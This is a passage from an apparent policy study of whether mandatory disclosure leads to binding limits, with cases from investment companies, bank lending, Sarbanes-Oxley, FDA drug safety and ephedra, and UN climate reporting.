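The SEC sent out questionnaires and received answers from about 700 companies. It inspected the books of about 100, gave each company a draft report to comment on, and held public hearings on 250. The hearings produced 33,000 pages of transcript. The study took longer than Congress had allowed, partly because the SEC had to reopen it when insiders looted several more companies.

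Senators introduced a bill in March 1940. The Senate banking committee's report, *Investment Company Act of 1940 and Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (Wagner, 1940), calls the bill an outgrowth of the study and states that the study supplied much of its data. Nearly every witness at the hearings conceded the need for a national law, though companies objected to parts of the bill. Industry representatives then spent about five weeks redrafting it with the SEC, and almost every company that had opposed the first version endorsed the second. One industry representative told the committee that companies would rather know the rules than remain uncertain.

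The final act restricted dealings between investment companies and their insiders, and required companies to get shareholders' consent before changing their basic investment policy. Most of these limits on conduct took effect within months. The U.S. Congress (1940) cited the SEC study in the act's opening findings, as it had cited the FTC inquiry five years earlier.

The 1940 act belongs in the strongest grade, although not by much, because there is a good objection to crediting the study with it. New York's attorney general had recommended putting investment trusts under the state's banking supervisor in 1928, and a Senate committee had called for safeguards, including a ban on pyramiding, in 1934. Congress might have legislated sooner if it had not ordered a study, since inquiries are also a way to postpone decisions. But neither the crash of 1929 nor the committee's report had produced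 a law, and no new crash explains why one passed in 1940. The difference by then was that the SEC had a detailed record on nearly every large company in the industry, and the companies had stopped disputing that they needed regulation.

Disclosure to investors also contributed to the 1940 act, but lawmakers were moved by the failure of the reporting regime rather than by the information in the reports. Investment companies were subject to the 1933 act, and accounted for more than half the value of common stock registered under it by the end of 1939. Healy argued that the abuses committed since 1933 tended to prove disclosure inadequate for this industry, and added that many of the companies had never had to register. Measured from the 1933 act, binding regulation took seven years instead of five.

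Disclosure can also reduce companies' opposition to limits by changing their products. Congress ordered rollover ratings for sport utility vehicles in 2000. *Eighteen Major Cases* credits the ratings with encouraging manufacturers to introduce stabilising technology sooner, which left the industry with little reason to fight a minimum safety standard. In 2005, Congress ordered regulators to issue one.

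### Mortgage disclosure and community reinvestment

In the early 1970s, community groups in Chicago and other cities documented how banks were withdrawing from inner-city neighbourhoods. One of their leaders, Gale Cincotta, found an ally in William Proxmire, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Proxmire sponsored the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which required banks to report each year where they were making home loans. It passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45. Two years later, Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act, which required banks to meet the credit needs of the communities where they operated.

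The data had very little time to influence the second act, which came two years later. Congress could have seen at most one or two rounds of annual reports by then. Those reports also gave only the location of approved and purchased loans, leaving out rejected applications and the race, sex and income of applicants. They could show that a neighbourhood was getting few mortgages, but not whether banks were turning away people who could have repaid them. Congress did not require the missing details until 1989.

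The data could still have had some influence, since figures on where loans were made are relevant to a law about neglected communities. However, *Eighteen Major Cases* does not link the 1975 reports to the 1977 act. A simpler explanation is that the same movement, which had gathered its own evidence before the first law, won both laws in quick succession. This case belongs in the weakest grade unless someone finds a committee report that draws on the bank figures or a vote that changed because of them.

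It is also doubtful whether the Community Reinvestment Act is a limit in the full sense. It set no minimum number of loans. Its main sanction was that regulators would consider a bank's lending record when the bank asked to merge with another, so a bank with no plans to merge had little to fear. But an enforceable condition on mergers resembles a licence requirement, which does count as a limit. The act is best treated as a weak limit, on mergers more than on lending. Lending was also already subject to some rules before 1975, because Congress had passed a law against discrimination in lending in 1974.

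The Federal Reserve first refused a merger on these grounds in 1989, twelve years after the act and fourteen after the reporting duty, when it turned down Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. The limit was in force before then, because regulators could have refused a merger sooner, but borrowers in a neglected neighbourhood would have noticed little difference until the first refusal.

By then the mortgage data were having more effect. In 1988 the Atlanta Journal-Constitution published "The Color of Money", a series on banks' avoidance of certain neighbourhoods that drew national attention. Regulators used the data to judge merger requests, and advocacy groups that tracked individual banks petitioned against mergers by those with poor records. Many banks improved their lending in the 1990s. In this case, disclosure contributed most clearly by making an existing limit harder to ignore.

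### From company reports to Sarbanes-Oxley

For most of the twentieth century, scandals in corporate finance led mainly to more disclosure. After a wave of takeovers in the 1960s, Congress required bidders to disclose offers for large blocks of a company's shares. When 160 brokerages failed, Congress required brokers to report on their management and financial stability. In the late 1970s, management failures at large corporations led the SEC to require reports on whether directors were independent and attended meetings.

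At least one important exception was the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which followed publicity about corporate bribes and illegal campaign contributions. *Eighteen Major Cases* treats the law as another extension of transparency, but it also made bribing foreign officials a crime. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was therefore not the first limit on the conduct of companies that file reports, and counting the bribery ban makes the interval 43 years instead of 68.

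Enron, the largest energy trader in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after its executives hid huge losses from investors. Prosecutors charged its auditor, Arthur Andersen, with destroying documents. Similar scandals followed at WorldCom, Tyco and other large companies. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy filing.

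Much of the act concerns disclosure and verification. Chief executives had to certify their companies' financial reports, managers became responsible for internal controls over those reports, and a new board could set auditing standards and fine accounting firms. Two provisions limited conduct. One restricted the consulting services an auditor could sell to a company whose books it checked, and the other made accounting firms rotate the partner in charge of an audit every five years. The act also raised the maximum prison term for securities fraud to 25 years.

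Even these limits served to make the reports more reliable. They apply to auditors and don't restrict the business risks a company may take. An energy trader with independent auditors could make the same disastrous bets as Enron, as long as it reported them honestly.

Sarbanes-Oxley belongs in the weakest grade, and in this case there is positive evidence of another cause. Enron's reports concealed the danger, so they could not have alerted Congress to it. The bankruptcy and the scandals that followed prompted the law. The 68 years therefore do not measure how long Congress needed to learn from company accounts. The eight months after Enron are more informative about the speed of legislation, but they measure the response to a focusing event.

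### Why the core is still disclosure

More than ninety years after the 1933 act, the basic federal rule still requires an ordinary company selling shares to tell the truth and leaves the investor to decide whether to buy. Investment companies, utilities and auditors became subject to separate limits, but Congress never gave the SEC a general power to block the sale of unsound securities. This core regime is therefore censored in the count at over ninety years, meaning that it has not yet led to binding limits.

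One reason is the size of the job. Douglas, who wanted more control over which securities reached the market, admitted that a federal agency with that power would face work "a thousand fold more complex" than regulating railroads, because it would have to judge every kind of business. He proposed that industry bodies do most of the judging under government supervision. Officials also might not judge well. Douglas expected competition, new technology and recessions to destroy a substantial part of industrial investment in any event, and an agency that refused every risky company would refuse some very good ones.

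Consent is another reason disclosure has a better claim to be a complete remedy in securities law than in pollution law. A shareholder can read the prospectus and decline to buy, but a family living beside a chemical plant cannot avoid its fumes by reading a report on them. The argument is weakest for small investors who cannot interpret the documents, although Douglas thought they would get some indirect protection because experts would read the filings and their judgement would affect the price.

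Financial disclosure has also acquired powerful supporters. Graham's essay *Disclosure Dilemmas*, which argues that transparency is no quick fix for AI either, notes that investors backed its expansion, companies found the data useful, and accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on it. Congress has required American trade unions to report on their own finances since 1959, but those reports had no such support. *Eighteen Major Cases* says that the Labor Department received only 8,000 requests for them in 1999, when the rule covered 13 million union members, and that the reports had barely improved in forty years.

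These supporters have reason to ask for better information after each scandal, and lawmakers can usually describe a financial scandal as a failure of information. Lawmakers have extended the use of disclosure beyond investor protection, as when Congress used company reports to address the trade in conflict minerals.

The regime's survival is weak evidence that it works. Leuz and Wysocki (2015) review the research on the 1933 and 1934 acts in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* and find it inconclusive but slightly unfavorable to the acts. Early studies found that investors in new share issues earned about the same returns after the acts as before. One found little sign of fraudulent accounts before the acts, when many companies already published financial statements voluntarily. Supporters reply that returns on new issues varied less afterwards, which suggests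 that investors could judge risks better. Critics answer that riskier borrowers may have moved to private sales, where the rules did not apply. The acts covered all exchange-traded companies at once, during the Depression, so researchers have no good comparison group.

A fairer test came in 1964, when Congress extended the reporting duty to larger companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Companies on the New York Stock Exchange were already reporting, so researchers could compare the two groups. Leuz and Wysocki describe two studies that did this. One found that the newly covered companies had large share-price gains and better operating performance, and the other found that their share prices became less volatile. A third study, using a different approach, found no significant effect on company value, possibly because most of these companies were already sending certified accounts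 to their shareholders. On balance, the 1964 evidence somewhat favours disclosure, but none of these studies compared disclosure with a rule that let officials refuse unsound securities.

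## Drug labels and adverse-event reports

In American drug regulation, reports of harm can lead to restrictions on a medicine within a few years, without any new law. But Congress passed the laws that allow this in 1938, after a mass poisoning, and in 1962, after thousands of birth defects, and extended them in 2007 after a scandal over a painkiller. The 1938 law required drug companies to show that new medicines were safe, 24 years before they had to report adverse reactions.

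### From honest labels to proof of safety

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines from interstate trade. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, explains that companies could sell a drug without first sending the government any information. Drugs had to meet standards of strength and purity, and officials who objected to a label had to prove that it was false and misleading. Because the purity standards restricted what companies could sell, the act was not purely a disclosure regime, but it did not require anyone to show that a medicine was safe.

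Even false labels were hard to stop. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled for the seller of a worthless cancer treatment, holding that the act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity but not false promises of a cure. Congress banned such promises the next year, but only where the seller intended to defraud. Under that standard, a jury found for Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes, even though the government produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

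In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the act, recommended rewriting it completely. A bill reached the Senate that year and stalled. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide that contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed 107 people, many of them children. In June 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which for the first time required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before putting it on the market.

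The enactment interval is 32 years, and the case belongs in the weakest grade because Congress learned about the elixir from the deaths, not from company disclosures. The labelling law may still have contributed, because cases like Barlett's showed officials its limits, and FDA was calling the act out of date four years before the poisoning. Lawmakers who limited investment companies in 1940 were also responding to a failed disclosure rule, but the failure of the drug labelling law had not been enough to advance the bill.

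### Reporting and approval in the same law

Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing its application unless FDA objected, so a drug was in effect approved if its reviewer was too slow or overworked to object in time.

FDA began to collect reports of drug reactions in the 1950s. In 1952 it investigated the antibiotic chloramphenicol and found that it had caused nearly 180 cases of blood disease, many of them fatal. In 1954, according to FDA's timeline of drug regulation, the agency enlisted hospital pharmacists and medical record librarians, and later the American Medical Association, in a voluntary reporting programme. Nobody had a legal duty to report, and new drugs already needed a safety review, so the eight years from this programme to the 1962 law should not be counted as an example of reporting that led to limits.

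The 1962 law owed more to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors widely prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, reviewed the American application. Clarke recounts in *50 Years Ago* that Kelsey found the safety data incomplete and refused approval despite growing pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link thalidomide to severe birth defects. It had harmed thousands of children in Europe, many of them born with missing or shortened arms and legs.

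Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had already called for stricter drug laws, but few people in Congress had listened. After the Washington Post reported what Kelsey had done, Congress returned to his bill and passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective, not just safe, using well-controlled studies. FDA had 180 days to evaluate an application, and a drug could not go on sale until the agency approved it. The law also required companies to record adverse events and report them promptly.

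Congress adopted mandatory drug reporting and premarket approval together, so there is no interval between them to measure, and drug reporting is not an example of disclosure leading to binding regulation.

Thalidomide explains the timing of the law better than its content. FDA had kept the drug off the market under the 1938 act, so the episode gave little reason to require proof that drugs work. That idea came from hearings Kefauver had held in the preceding years, at which clinical pharmacologists explained how a well-controlled study differed from the typical drug study. The government had gathered the relevant information itself, as it had in the SEC's inquiry into investment companies, but unlike that inquiry, the hearings did not lead to a law until a disaster gave Congress a reason to act.

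The new standard also took a long time to reach older drugs. Companies had put about 4,000 on the market between 1938 and 1962 after showing only that they were safe. FDA did not commission a review of their effectiveness until 1966, and it started a programme to carry out the review's recommendations in 1968. The Supreme Court upheld the effectiveness requirement in 1973, eleven years after Congress adopted it.

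### What Congress added after Vioxx

Merck withdrew the arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Scudellari, in *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet?*, cites estimates that 88,000 to 139,000 Americans had heart attacks while taking it and that as many as 55,000 died. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* attributes the public outcry largely to the drug having stayed on the market despite early concerns about its side effects.

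Before Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act in 2007, FDA mostly had to ask companies to keep studying a drug after approval. It could compel certain studies, but about 90 percent of post-approval studies between 1990 and 2004 were ones that companies had agreed to do, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs, therefore slightly overstates the limits on FDA when it reports that the agency could only seek written commitments, which no statute or regulation required. From March 2008, the agency could order safety studies and clinical trials, and fine companies that failed to carry them out. It could also order a label change if negotiations with the company failed.

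The act also told FDA to build a national system for finding drug risks in health-care data. This was a sensible response to Vioxx, because individual reports are poor at revealing an increase in something as common as heart attacks. A doctor whose elderly arthritis patient has a heart attack may have little reason to suspect the painkiller. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) reports that the evidence behind Vioxx's withdrawal came from randomised trials or pooled analyses.

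These powers mostly produce more information. The agency learns about a risk from a safety study, and doctors and patients learn about it from the label. The 2007 act therefore added stronger disclosure requirements to an existing limit, 45 years after Congress made adverse-event reporting mandatory.

| Law | Year | Main change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Food and Drugs Act | 1906 | Ban on mislabelled and adulterated drugs | Exposure of filthy meatpacking plants |
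| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 1938 | Safety evidence before sale | 107 deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide |
| Kefauver-Harris Amendments | 1962 | FDA approval, proof of effectiveness and mandatory adverse-event reports | Thalidomide birth defects |
| FDA Amendments Act | 2007 | Power to order safety studies and label changes | Withdrawal of Vioxx |

### Acting on reports without a new law

Standing authority is a regulator's existing power to restrict an activity without new legislation. Suppose that doctors see liver failure in patients who take a new blood-pressure pill. Some of the doctors tell the manufacturer, which must pass the reports to FDA. Agency staff notice the cluster and treat it as a safety signal, meaning a possible link between a drug and a harm that deserves investigation. They can seek a warning on the label, alert doctors, restrict who may take the pill or, in the worst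 case, have it taken off the market. None of this requires a new law, because Congress decided decades ago that a company needs approval to sell a drug.

Onakpoya and his co-authors observe that manufacturers sometimes withdraw a drug voluntarily before a regulator forces them to, so a report can lead to a withdrawal without an order. Manufacturers have less reason to fear reports that go to an agency with no power over the product, as some AI incident reports might.

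But a regulator with standing authority may hardly use it, as happened with EPA and toxic air pollutants before 1990. FDA's power is easier to use, partly because a drug decision usually concerns one product, while an air standard applies to an entire industry. FDA can also start with a mild step, such as an extra sentence on a label, while EPA's choice was in practice all or nothing.

Studies of single drugs measure how quickly regulators and companies act once a reporting system is in place. The intervals start with a report of harm or a drug's approval, not when a reporting duty was adopted, so they can't be averaged with the four years between the Toxics Release Inventory and the 1990 air-pollution law.

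### From the first report to withdrawal

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) conducted the largest study of withdrawals, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical databases for products that companies or regulators had withdrawn anywhere in the world. They started with 644 and left out, among others, herbal products, non-prescription medicines and products dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462, they looked for the earliest published report of the relevant adverse reaction and the year any country first withdrew the product.

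The median interval between the two was 6 years, and the middle half of the products took between 1 and 15 years. For products launched after 1960, the median was 3 years, and the middle half took between 0 and 8 years.

Some of the halving in the delay comes from how the data were collected rather than from the modern drug laws. The study stopped at 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 could enter it only if somebody reported a reaction and some country withdrew the drug within about nine years, while a drug launched in 1930 had more than eighty years to qualify. Recent drugs with long delays are missing because their withdrawals had not happened by the time the study ended. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent shortening among drugs launched after 1960. But they also report that more than 80 percent of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared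 with just over half for the whole set.

Drugs launched more recently had their first published report of harm sooner, which accounts for most of the fall in the time between launch and withdrawal. Decisions did not come any faster after a report was published. The researchers suggest that this is partly because it is difficult to establish that a drug caused the harm.

The three-year median also doesn't measure how often a report leads to a withdrawal, because the study includes only withdrawn drugs. Fewer than 2 percent of the new drugs FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 later came off the market. Doctors and companies reported adverse reactions to many of the rest, and those drugs are still on sale, often rightly, because their benefits outweigh the harm.

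The first withdrawal of a drug does not protect patients everywhere. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. The painkiller metamizole is an extreme example from the same team's 2015 study. The first recorded death was in 1952, but no country withdrew the drug until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. It stayed on sale elsewhere with changes to the label.

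That 2015 study covered 95 drugs for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38 percent came off the market within a year of the first reported death, 15 percent in the second year, and 47 percent after more than two years. The delay had not shortened over sixty years.

The evidence behind these decisions was often weak. In the study of 462 products, the best available evidence was case reports for 71 percent of withdrawals. A case report usually describes one patient or a few, without a comparison group. The share fell from 85 percent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35 percent for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 products. For most of the period, then, regulators and companies removed drugs without waiting for a formal study. The ephedra dispute shows how much harder it is to act on similar evidence when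 the law puts the burden of proof on the regulator.

### What happens to a safety signal

Withdrawal is the rarest response to a report. The best evidence on the more common responses comes from *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), which followed 603 potential signals that FDA had found in its database of adverse-event reports and made public between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the agency had resolved 413 of them. It took some regulatory action on 322 of those (78 percent) and none on the other 91.

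All but three of those 322 actions included a change to the drug's label. FDA issued a safety communication or another public statement in 59 cases. The usual result was therefore more disclosure, so the 78 percent figure is not the share of reports that led to limits. More disclosure may be right for most drugs, since a warning can help keep a drug from patients it would hurt while leaving it available to the rest.

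That figure covers only signals that FDA staff had already picked out of a far larger number of individual reports, so the chance that any one report leads to action is much lower. It also leaves out 190 signals that were still unresolved. FDA had acted on 53 percent of all 603 signals. The gap between the two figures will probably narrow, because the agency had resolved 93 percent of the signals that were at least three years old.

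It is less clear whether the actions were correct. The researchers looked more closely at 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, and found relevant published research on 57 of those FDA had resolved. At least one study supported the agency's action in only 17 of the 57 cases. None of the four relevant assessments from Sentinel, the monitoring system FDA built after the 2007 act, supported the agency's action. Either FDA had evidence it did not publish, or it was acting on signals that needed a fuller investigation. It is unclear from the study which explanation is right. In either case, standing authority lets a regulator act before outside researchers have confirmed the danger. This saves time if the signal is real, but puts an unnecessary warning on a useful drug if it is not.

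### Did the 2007 powers make FDA faster?

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, published by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues in February 2026, compares drugs approved before and after the new powers took effect. It covers all 560 novel therapeutics that FDA approved from 2001 to 2019, 164 of them before 25 March 2008 and 396 after, and follows them to the end of 2024. It records when FDA first took a serious safety action on each drug, meaning a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) or a safety communication.

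The FDA took such an action for 130 of the drugs, or 23 percent, over a median follow-up of about twelve years. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that only 1.4 percent of the drugs were withdrawn.

The main comparison was inconclusive. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, the researchers estimated that the time to the first action under the new law was 40 percent of what it had been before. But the confidence interval ran from 15 percent to 107 percent, so the improvement could have been large or nonexistent. The share of drugs with an action in their first five years fell from 21 percent before the act to 14 percent after it, but that difference could also be due to chance.

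A clearer result was that, among drugs with a safety action within five years of approval, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The researchers point out that the 2007 act set deadlines for negotiating label changes and let FDA impose a change if the company would not agree, which could explain the faster actions. This is plausible, but the comparison leaves out every drug with no early action, and the drugs had also changed. FDA has approved more of them through expedited routes, and drugs with fast-track or breakthrough status tended to have earlier safety actions. The researchers emphasise that the study was not designed to establish what caused the change.

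The choice of outcome may also hide some of the effect. Doernberg and his co-authors did not count ordinary label warnings, where a power to order label changes would be most useful. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* did count them, and found a safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Thirty-three of the drugs had received new warnings or precautions, and two had come off the market for safety reasons. A count of boxed warnings alone would have missed most of these actions, although one would expect more safety problems to emerge with these drugs because FDA approved them on preliminary evidence.

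The 2007 act may have accelerated some early decisions, but nobody has shown that it made the system as a whole faster. FDA could act on reports before 2007, and new powers may well matter less to an agency that already has some.

### Ephedra

Ephedra, or ma huang, is a Chinese herb that contains stimulants called ephedrine alkaloids. In the 1990s American companies sold it in pills, powders and teas for weight loss and energy. Because they sold it as a dietary supplement, they did not need the FDA's approval or have to report adverse events, as they would have for a new prescription drug.

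*Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra* (Crosse, 2003), a GAO official's testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the rules under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994. The Act required labels to list ingredients, but it did not require companies to get approval, register with FDA, identify their products to the agency or pass on reports of harm. FDA could still act against a supplement that presented a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury", but it had to establish the risk itself, whereas the maker of a new drug has to establish that the drug is safe.

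FDA knew early about the problem with ephedra. It warned doctors in September 1994 and warned consumers about one brand in February 1995. In August 1996 more than half the members of its food advisory committee concluded that they could not identify a safe level and recommended taking the products off the market. By June 1997 the agency had over 800 adverse-event reports on ephedra, more than for any other supplement, and some described strokes and other serious events in young adults.

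FDA then proposed restricting ephedra products without banning them. Each serving would have to contain less than 8 milligrams of ephedrine alkaloids, and companies would not be allowed to combine ephedra with other stimulants such as caffeine. Labels would have to include warnings and an instruction not to use the product for more than seven days.

The agency received about 14,775 comments, most from people who took or distributed the supplements. Industry groups and the federal office that represents small businesses called the adverse-event reports poor and unreliable. The House science committee asked GAO to investigate.

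GAO's *Dietary Supplements* (1999) found that the number and type of reports justified considering some action, but that the evidence for the specific limits was weak. FDA had based the 8-milligram limit on only 13 reports of questionable quality, and the seven-day limit on studies of people who had taken the stimulants for much longer. It had not analyzed whether ephedra caused the reported events. It had also used the number of serious events to estimate the rule's benefits, without recording which events it considered serious.

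In April 2000, FDA dropped the dose and duration limits, explaining in *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids; Withdrawal in Part* (2000) that it needed to consider more information. Days earlier, the agency had concluded that ephedra supplements posed a significant public health hazard.

GAO's criticism of the evidence for the dose limit was reasonable. Thirteen poorly documented reports can't show that 8 milligrams is dangerous and 7 is not. Reports of harm are better suited to deciding whether a product should be on sale than to finding a safe dose. Similarly, the Toxics Release Inventory's figures in pounds could support technology standards but not health standards. FDA had chosen a milder remedy than its committee recommended, but that remedy was harder to support with evidence.

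As a result, though, drugs and supplements with closely related ingredients came under different rules. In September 2001 the FDA barred certain over-the-counter drugs that combined ephedrine with a painkiller or a stimulant, while supplements that combined ephedra with caffeine stayed on sale.

Metabolife International, which sold a popular ephedra product, had the largest set of records of harm held by any manufacturer but no duty to send them to FDA. It collected them through a telephone line for customers with health questions. Crosse reported that the records from May 1997 to July 2002 included 14,684 calls that described at least one adverse event. Among them GAO counted 18 reports of heart attacks, 26 of strokes, 43 of seizures and 5 of deaths. In 97 percent of the records of serious events that listed the amount taken, the customer reported staying within the recommended amount. Many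 of the records were hard to read or contained only a word or two about the event, and the company did not follow up systematically.

Pressure on the industry grew in 2003. A review by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found enough serious cases in young adults to justify further study of whether ephedra was the cause. Illinois banned ephedra, and the largest specialist chain of supplement shops stopped selling it. By July FDA had received 2,277 reports about ephedra, 15 times as many as for the next most reported herbal supplement. FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004), issued in February, banned ephedra supplements. It took effect in April, after a federal court denied two manufacturers' request to block it immediately.

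The ban came ten years after the 1994 act, nearly seven after the proposed rule and eleven after the earliest reports in FDA's count. Eleven years is well above the interquartile range for drugs launched after 1960. The comparison is rough, because the study of 462 products excluded herbal ones and took the date of the first report from the published literature. It is still consistent with the idea that the burden of proof slows a regulator.

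Unlike the drug laws, the ephedra ban grew out of reports of harm. The reports preceded the 1997 proposal, which FDA said it had developed in response to them, and they remained part of the evidence for the ban, along with published research and the known pharmacology of the stimulants. The reports were voluntary, however. The 1994 act required disclosure of ingredients, from which FDA could learn which products contained ephedra but not whom they had hurt.

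Congress did not require supplement companies to report serious adverse events to FDA until 2006, after the ban. The same law extended the duty to over-the-counter drugs sold without individual approval. In 2003, Crosse had cited an estimate that FDA was receiving reports of fewer than 1 percent of the adverse events associated with supplements. The 2006 law did not introduce premarket approval, so a company could still sell a new supplement without first proving to FDA that it was safe.

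## Climate reporting under the UN convention, compared with the ozone treaties

The FDA can force a drug off the market because Congress gave it that power. No international body has comparable power over governments. A treaty limit applies only to countries that accept it, and they can usually withdraw later.

The UN climate convention of 1992 required countries to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Five and a half years later, governments adopted binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol, although emissions did not count against them until 2008. The countries' reports had little to do with that decision. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries must still report but choose their own targets. To protect the ozone layer, governments also adopted a treaty first and limits later, and a limit took effect about four years after the first treaty.

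### Agreeing to meet before agreeing on limits

Under the framework-and-protocol method, governments first adopt a framework convention, which defines the problem, sets up regular meetings and obliges members to share information. Later they negotiate a protocol, a separate treaty that can contain limits. A country that has joined the convention is not bound by the protocol until it joins that as well.

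*Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (Gehring, 2007) explains the permanent meetings as a response to "sleeping treaties", such as a 1940 agreement on nature protection in the Americas. That agreement created no lasting body, so nobody was responsible for revising it as circumstances changed. Environmental problems change with the economy and technology, and governments often start work on them before the science is clear. Governments therefore leave some matters open and set up a body to settle them later.

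The first step can include limits. To join the 1976 convention on pollution in the Mediterranean, a country also had to accept two protocols with substantive rules. The conventions on air pollution (1979), the ozone layer (1985) and the climate (1992) began without hard limits because, as Gehring recounts, governments could not agree on any.

This history makes it hard to credit the reports with later limits. A treaty that only requires reporting is often what remains after an attempt at limits has failed. When that happens, the campaign for limits is older than the first report. The claim that the reports prompted the limits then fails the hoop test, and the case belongs in the middle grade at best.

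Gehring argues that a framework convention still changes later bargaining, because governments have to compile data, listen to new scientific findings and face repeated demands from other countries and from groups at home. He also cites critics, including Downs, Danish and Barsoom, who doubt that treaties which start without real obligations grow stronger over time. One reason to share that doubt is that a reluctant government can join such a treaty while giving up almost nothing, and then take part in every meeting where others try to strengthen it.

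### What countries accepted in 1992

Governments adopted the climate convention on 9 May 1992. It came into force on 21 March 1994, ninety days after the fiftieth country ratified it. The United States was the fourth country to ratify, in October 1992, after Mauritius, the Seychelles and the Marshall Islands (United Nations treaty record, 1992).

The UN climate convention requires every member to compile a national inventory of the greenhouse gases it emits and those that its forests and other "sinks" absorb. Members must use comparable methods, and the convention's secretariat must publish their reports.

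The convention gave richer countries less time to report. Its Annex I lists the developed countries and the former communist countries then moving to market economies. Annex I countries had six months from the convention's entry into force to file a first report, so the earliest reports were due in September 1994. Other countries had three years, or longer if they were waiting for money to pay for the work, and the least developed countries could report when they chose. Annex I countries also had to describe their climate policies and estimate how much each policy would change their emissions.

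The convention set a loose target by requiring Annex I countries to report on their policies "with the aim of returning" their emissions to 1990 levels. The deadline is in a different subparagraph, where governments only recognised that a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. A government that adopted a mild energy policy and missed the 1990 level had therefore not clearly broken any rule. According to Gehring, disagreement had blocked a clause committing members to stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions.

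Enforcement was also weak. A country could take another to the International Court of Justice over its obligations only if both had declared in advance that they accepted the court's jurisdiction. Otherwise the dispute would go to conciliation and end in a recommendation, which the countries only had to consider in good faith. The convention is best classified as a disclosure regime, despite its language about limiting emissions.

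The convention required the first conference of its members to review whether the 1990 aim was adequate and take "appropriate action", which could include amending the aim. A second review was due by the end of 1998, with others to follow at regular intervals until the convention had met its objective of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. The convention did not specify the outcome of a review, so a conference could have found the aim adequate and taken no further action.

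### The decision in Berlin

The first conference opened in Berlin on 28 March 1995, a week after the treaty's deadline. Its decisions appear in the convention secretariat's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its First Session* (UNFCCC, 1995). On 7 April, the members concluded that the commitments of the Annex I countries were "not adequate". They agreed to negotiate a protocol or similar instrument with numerical limits for those countries, for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and to finish in 1997. Developing countries would take on no new commitments. This decision became known as the Berlin Mandate.

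The first national reports had little visible influence on the Berlin Mandate. The UNFCCC's provisional record of the conference lists the review of those reports and the review of the commitments as separate items. The members adopted the mandate at their ninth plenary meeting. At the tenth, on the same day, they ordered the first in-depth reviews of the national reports, to be finished by the next year's conference if possible, and urged Annex I countries that had not yet filed a report to do so. They therefore called the commitments inadequate before any expert team had examined how countries were carrying them out.

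The delegates did have some information, since their request for a "second" summary of the reports implies that the secretariat had already produced one. But even the later reviews left out the most awkward figure, the sum of national projected emissions, which would have shown whether the Annex I countries as a group were on course to return to 1990 levels. Reviewers could combine data from different countries, but the conference told them not to add up these projections.

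The Berlin review's decision found fault with the wording of the treaty's commitments. The main flaw was that the aim concerned emissions at the end of the 1990s, and the treaty gave no figure for later years. Anyone could see this without reading the national reports. A glossary entry by Vanuatu's National Advisory Board instead describes the review as finding that "progress" was not adequate. If that were right, the national reports would have been the obvious evidence.

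Countries had also proposed strict limits before the reviews began. An alliance of small island states had formally submitted a protocol requiring Annex I countries to cut emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2005. Germany had proposed a 10 percent cut by 2005 and 15 to 20 percent by 2010.

The Berlin decision therefore belongs in the weakest grade, and there is evidence of another cause. The treaty required a review in 1995, and governments that had failed to get limits in 1992 used it to try again. The review probably affected the timing of the decision more than the reports did.

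### Kyoto's long wait

Negotiators were supposed to begin with an analysis of what cuts were possible. According to a UNFCCC note on the start of the talks, this analysis was meant to assist the negotiation step by step. It was of limited help, and Morrissey (1996), in *Global Climate Change*, a report for the US Congress, found that American negotiators did not think it had yielded enough information to set a target for 2005. They wanted targets for some point between 2010 and 2020 instead, partly because power plants and factories last a long time and later targets would let companies replace them on their normal schedule.

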